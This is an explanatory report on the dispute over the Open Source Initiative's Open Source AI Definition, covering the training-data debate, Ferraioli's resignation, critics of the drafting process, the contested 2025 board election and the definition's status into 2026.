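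The computer scientist Stefano Zacchiroli liked the idea but pointed out that "equivalent" synthetic data is as vague a standard as the OSI's "substantially equivalent" system, which Ferraioli and Callaway had criticized. Ferraioli admitted that this was "kicking the can down the road a bit" and wanted developers to justify each substitution publicly. Synthetic data can also be hard to make well, and careless methods may reproduce details about real patients.

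The OSI wants open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where developers often can't share data. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over software, wouldn't call a system free if its developers withheld medical data, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). But it accepts that there can be good moral reasons to withhold the data and that using the system may be ethically excusable. Under this approach, a hospital can publish and use such a model but can't call it free.

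The open source label has practical value because the European Union's AI Act has lighter rules for free and open source AI, as a panelist noted at FOSDEM. Ferraioli would rather use another term for models released without their data, and compared them to freeware, which is free to use but comes without source code. Ferraioli liked the idea of several levels of openness but thought it would be too complicated in practice.

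### Would open source AI become a tiny niche?

The OSI argued in its FAQ that a data requirement would limit open source AI to a "tiny" niche of systems that developers can train on open data. Cassel found several counterexamples by the end of 2024. The French company Pleias had released more than 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text, the research institute Ai2 was publishing models with their training data, and the chipmaker AMD had released small models with full training details.

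More models with openly available training data came out in 2025. In June, the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it. In November, Ai2 released Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion parameters, along with its data and code. Some useful models would therefore still qualify as open source if the definition required sharing training data. That requirement would exclude most of the popular open-weight models, including Llama and DeepSeek's, but the OSAID excludes Llama too.

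How many models would qualify also depends on what "open data" means. Ferraioli accepted OLMo after Ai2 put its dataset, Dolma, under an open data license, but rejected Pythia because its dataset, the Pile, had no license. The Open Source Initiative, however, lists Pythia as having passed its review. One forum participant objected that Dolma has the same problem as the Pile, since Ai2 hadn't checked the license of every web page in it. A license on a collection doesn't necessarily cover the documents in it. The Common Pile avoids much of this problem by selecting documents according to their own licenses, but that leaves out most of the web.

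### Tom Callaway and the position of AWS

Tom Callaway, an open source technical strategist at AWS, made much the same argument. He warned that a loophole for data would "devalue the meaning of 'open source' in all other contexts". If there aren't enough good open datasets, he wrote on the forum, people should put time and money into creating them instead of lowering the standard. About the Pile's removal, he said that losing necessary source code is a serious problem for any project, whether an AI system or an ordinary software library. He didn't agree with Ferraioli on everything, and had doubts about comparing models to binaries.

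In their joint letter of May 2024, they went beyond data and asked the OSI to ban restrictions on what people do with a system's output. They also asked it to set up a certification process, since someone would have to decide what vague terms like "skilled person" mean in a given case. They signed the letter "AWS Open Source", and the OSI treated it as a statement from that team. The letter was therefore more than a personal opinion, though Amazon as a whole may not have adopted its position.

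Ferraioli published *On open source AI* on a personal website. On the FOSDEM panel in February 2025, Ferraioli mentioned the job at AWS but said the views were only "my own personal opinions".

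## Why did Ferraioli leave the Open Source Initiative, and what followed?

Ferraioli resigned from the OSI in late 2024, around the time it published the Open Source AI Definition. The fullest report is *AI definition*, an article on the German technology news site heise online about the LinkedIn post announcing the resignation. Ferraioli disagreed with the definition, but the post was mainly about how the OSI had developed it and how people had treated its critics.

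heise online called Ferraioli a long-standing member and named no office. Ferraioli's 2024 biography for the Software Freedom Conservancy mentions the AWS job and Open Source Stories but nothing at the OSI, so Ferraioli was probably an ordinary member. Members pay dues and help choose the board. According to Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*, individual members elect four directors, affiliated organizations elect four, and the board appoints another four.

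Ferraioli is known to have taken part in the drafting only as a critic, through forum posts and the letter with Tom Callaway. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has published the names of the volunteers who voted on the definition's components or tested it on AI systems, and Ferraioli isn't among them. Amanda Casari, Ferraioli's co-author, is listed as one of two reviewers of the language model OLMo. The OSI didn't publish the names of those who attended its first workshops in 2023, so Ferraioli may have attended one.

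### How the OSI drafted the definition

The OSI began researching open source AI in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. In early 2023 it suggested a slower process to its partners, modeled on the drafting of version 3 of the GNU General Public License and ending in 2025. The partners worried that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning by then, or that European regulators would define it themselves. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to have support from people who build, deploy, use and are affected by AI, and to come with examples of existing systems that met it.

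The OSI hired Mer Joyce, founder of the consultancy Do Big Good, to run the process. Joyce used "co-design", a set of methods for making decisions with the people they affect. Participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa adapted the four software freedoms to AI. Some people complained that in-person meetings shut them out, so most of the work moved online in February 2024. Anyone could comment on drafts in a public forum or ask questions at regular online town halls.

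Four working groups then each studied one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV. Their members voted on which components someone needs in order to use, study, modify and share the system. According to Mer Joyce of the Open Source Initiative, the organizers rated a component "required" if it received more than twice the average number of votes, "likely required" if it received between 1.5 times and twice the average, and "not required" if it received less than half the average. Training datasets fell in the middle category, "maybe required".

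The OSI left training data out of the next draft. It later explained that it had drawn the line between "maybe" and "likely" arbitrarily, to test whether a definition without training data would let in systems that clearly weren't open source. Volunteers tried the drafts on 13 systems, though most couldn't find enough documentation to finish. Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2 failed, as the OSI had hoped. These results didn't show that people could properly study and modify a system without its data, which Ferraioli doubted.

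In October 2024 the OSI held a two-day workshop in Paris on training data, with 18 experts. Their recommendations were still in draft when the board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition that month, but the release didn't depend on them. The OSI released the definition on 28 October. OSI members never voted on it, as the Debian developer Sam Johnston complained to Cassel.

### The resignation

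heise online's article shows no date, but it discusses reactions to the published definition. By 5 December 2024, Cassel had linked to a LinkedIn post by Ferraioli criticizing the process. The resignation therefore probably dates from late October or November.

According to heise online, Ferraioli alleged that the process lacked transparency and involved distorted narratives and deceptive arguments. Ferraioli also described personal attacks in which people used the words "liar" and "enemy of open source" and told Ferraioli to keep quiet. The article doesn't identify the attackers or say whether they worked for the OSI. Many commenters said they shared Ferraioli's concerns or had been through similar experiences, and heise online reported that others also planned to end their memberships.

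The OSI has conceded part of the complaint about transparency. It called the missing names from the early workshops an "omission in transparency" and acknowledged that the fast pace sometimes hindered consensus. Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, provides independent evidence that the debate turned bitter, reporting "considerable ill-feeling" after the release. None of this confirms the particular attacks Ferraioli described, but nobody seems to have publicly disputed them.

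The OSI let Ferraioli's argument circulate on its forum, where a thread called *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* quoted an industry analyst's account of it. This doesn't refute the allegation that the OSI did too little about abuse.

heise online made one mistake that could mislead readers about why Ferraioli left. It described the definition as narrow, with no room for models from Meta or Google because those companies don't publish their training data. But the OSAID doesn't require them to, as BigDATAwire reported on the day of the release. The OSI even lists a Google model, T5, among those that passed. Meta did object to the definition, under which Llama isn't open source, and told heise online that there was no single valid definition of open source AI. Ferraioli had the opposite objection, that the definition asks for too little.

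According to the article, Ferraioli also feared that companies would respond by making their technology less freely available. This fear makes more sense if it is about a lenient definition, because a company that can use the open source label without sharing its data has less reason to share it.

### Two other critics of the process

In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam Johnston argued that the OSI had decided, before consulting anyone, not to require training data. Johnston transcribed all 18 town halls with Whisper and found that the first, in January, had already raised the possibility that a detailed description of the data would be enough. Raising an option doesn't prove that the OSI had already chosen it, but Johnston thought its position hadn't moved all year despite steady protest.

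Johnston also claimed that the working groups had actually voted to require training data. Only the Llama 2 group, which included two Meta employees, could cast negative votes, and Johnston said that excluding those votes changed the result. The OSI called the difference in voting rules an oversight and said a recount without the negative votes gave the same result. Even if the OSI is right, its arbitrary cutoff had kept training data out of the draft, so the vote is weak evidence that participants didn't want to require it.

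Johnston reported being asked to contribute less often. This resembles Ferraioli's account of pressure to speak less, but it is much milder, and moderators sometimes have ordinary reasons for such a request. Johnston also suspected that corporate sponsors such as Cisco and Google had captured the process, but companies didn't all want the same thing. AWS's open source team asked for a stricter definition, Meta disliked the resulting one, and some companies complained that they hadn't had time to take an official position.

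In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Bradley Kuhn (2024), a policy fellow at the Software Freedom Conservancy, objected to the requirement that existing systems meet the definition. He thought this gave too much influence to companies that would benefit from having the OSI call their systems open source. The OSI's account confirms that the board set such a requirement. Kuhn also thought the OSI had acted too soon. Free software had been in wide industrial use for at least twelve years before the OSI published its original definition, while in 2024 few large AI systems existed to learn from.

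Kuhn was less certain than Ferraioli that an open system always needs public training data, and expected a good answer to take at least a decade. The OSI could meanwhile have published the same text as "recommendations", which would have given regulators less to work with but been easier to revise.

### The OSI's response

Carlo Piana, then chair of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) board, defended the process in the OSI's release announcement as "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair". The OSI says that more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries took part, and that over 40% were Black, Indigenous or other people of color. It wanted to reduce the disproportionate power that technical experts and activists in richer countries had held over such decisions. This aim partly explains why some experienced open source people felt sidelined, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the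 organizers had disregarded what participants told them.

The day after the release, six board members took questions from about 30 people at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, with Joyce moderating. Brockmeier (2024) reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* that Nithya Ruff, the head of the open source programs office at AWS, where Ferraioli worked, asked how people who disagreed with parts of the definition could work with the OSI. Board member Anne-Marie Scott said the simple answer was to keep talking, sometimes in private.

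Thierry Carrez, the vice chair, said the board had started without a strong position and that he was "very sympathetic" to the dissenters. But he thought some of the tension came from experts who applied what they knew about software and hadn't adjusted to the wider goal. Ferraioli had done machine learning research before working in open source, so that explanation doesn't fit her very well.

Brockmeier asked what the board would do about the loss of trust. Tracy Hinds replied that people had demanded a definition urgently, that the board had "felt that letdown", and that it needed to repair its relationship with lawyers and developers. Another board member, Sayeed Choudhury, called the result "a stable definition, but it's not permanent".

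Brockmeier's report of the session doesn't mention Ferraioli or personal attacks. The OSI later published a list of criticisms without comment. The list includes complaints that the process was undemocratic and that the OSI had chosen volunteers in a biased way, but it doesn't include harassment. The OSI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Ferraioli's allegations.

### The 2025 board election

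Opponents of the definition next tried to change the OSI from within. Kuhn ran for the board to get the OSAID repealed, alongside Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI director.

The first dispute was over Luke Faraone, a Debian developer whose opposition to the OSAID had prompted the candidacy. FOSS Force's *OSI's Roster of Board Election Candidates Doesn't Include Faraone* reported that an email to members set the deadline at 11:59 p.m. UTC on 17 February, while the OSI's website gave no time zone. Faraone filed at about 9 p.m. Pacific time that day, after the UTC deadline had passed, and the OSI rejected the nomination. Faraone's supporters saw this as unfair because the OSI had extended voting in 2023 after Maffulli emailed members the wrong closing date.

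Kuhn and Fontana did appear on the ballot, but the OSI removed them before counting the votes. Directors must sign an agreement to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". Both candidates signed only after crossing out that clause, which Fontana called a "self-imposed gag order". Hinds, by then the chair, said the agreement had existed in that form for five years, and Maffulli said that every other candidate and director had signed the version the board sent out. The OSI also excluded a third candidate, Bentley Hensel, for returning the agreement late.

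The clause would have let Kuhn argue and vote for repeal inside the board, but if he lost, he would have had to support the OSAID in public. That was a lot to ask of someone elected to oppose it. The OSI had a reasonable case for applying the same rule to everyone, but it should have checked who was eligible before the vote. Kuhn accused the OSI of tampering with the ballots.

The Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) reports that Piana kept his seat and Ruth Suehle won the other affiliate seat, with 47 valid ballots cast. McCoy Smith won the individual members' seat, with 148 valid ballots cast. The count left out the excluded candidates, so it doesn't show whether members would have elected someone who wanted repeal. Winning the vote wouldn't have guaranteed a seat either, because the OSI's bylaws let the sitting board reject the result, as Kuhn had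 pointed out before running.

In April the board acknowledged that supporters wanted better ways to give feedback and get a response, as both the election and the OSAID process had shown. It promised to check candidates' eligibility before future votes and to have them sign an agreement when nominated.

### New leadership and the definition in 2026

Maffulli stepped down in October 2025, after four years as the OSI's first executive director. Deborah Bryant, its former US policy director, took over temporarily, according to TFiR's *Open Source Initiative Launches Executive Director Search as Stefano Maffulli Steps Down*. FOSS Force's *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat* (2026) reported that "some think" the handling of the election led to his departure, without naming anyone. In the OSI's press release, Maffulli called the organization "well-positioned for the future". The coverage does not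 link the election dispute or Maffulli's departure to Ferraioli's resignation.

Duane O'Brien became executive director in April 2026. He had overseen the open source programs office at the bank Capital One, and when he was appointed, he hadn't said what he thought of the OSAID.

The OSI's description of the OSAID had meanwhile moved closer to what Ferraioli wanted. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) described the definition as requiring the complete training data, or detailed information for reproducing it "when distribution isn't possible", which makes sharing the data the default. But the text of version 1.0, which is more lenient, hadn't changed.

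FOSS Force (2025) reported that Amanda Brock, who runs the nonprofit OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, still opposed the OSAID a year later.

In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first in a series of meetings about the definition's future. The OSI's website still listed version 1.0 on 1 December, when the OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026), about a talk on the state of open source AI. Kuhn had predicted that the OSI would make only small updates, because withdrawing the definition would become harder once people relied on it. Two years later, the OSI had neither replaced nor withdrawn it.

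After resigning, Ferraioli continued to argue for access to training data, most notably on the FOSDEM panel in February 2025. There is no clear record that Ferraioli rejoined the OSI or made a later public statement about it or its definition.
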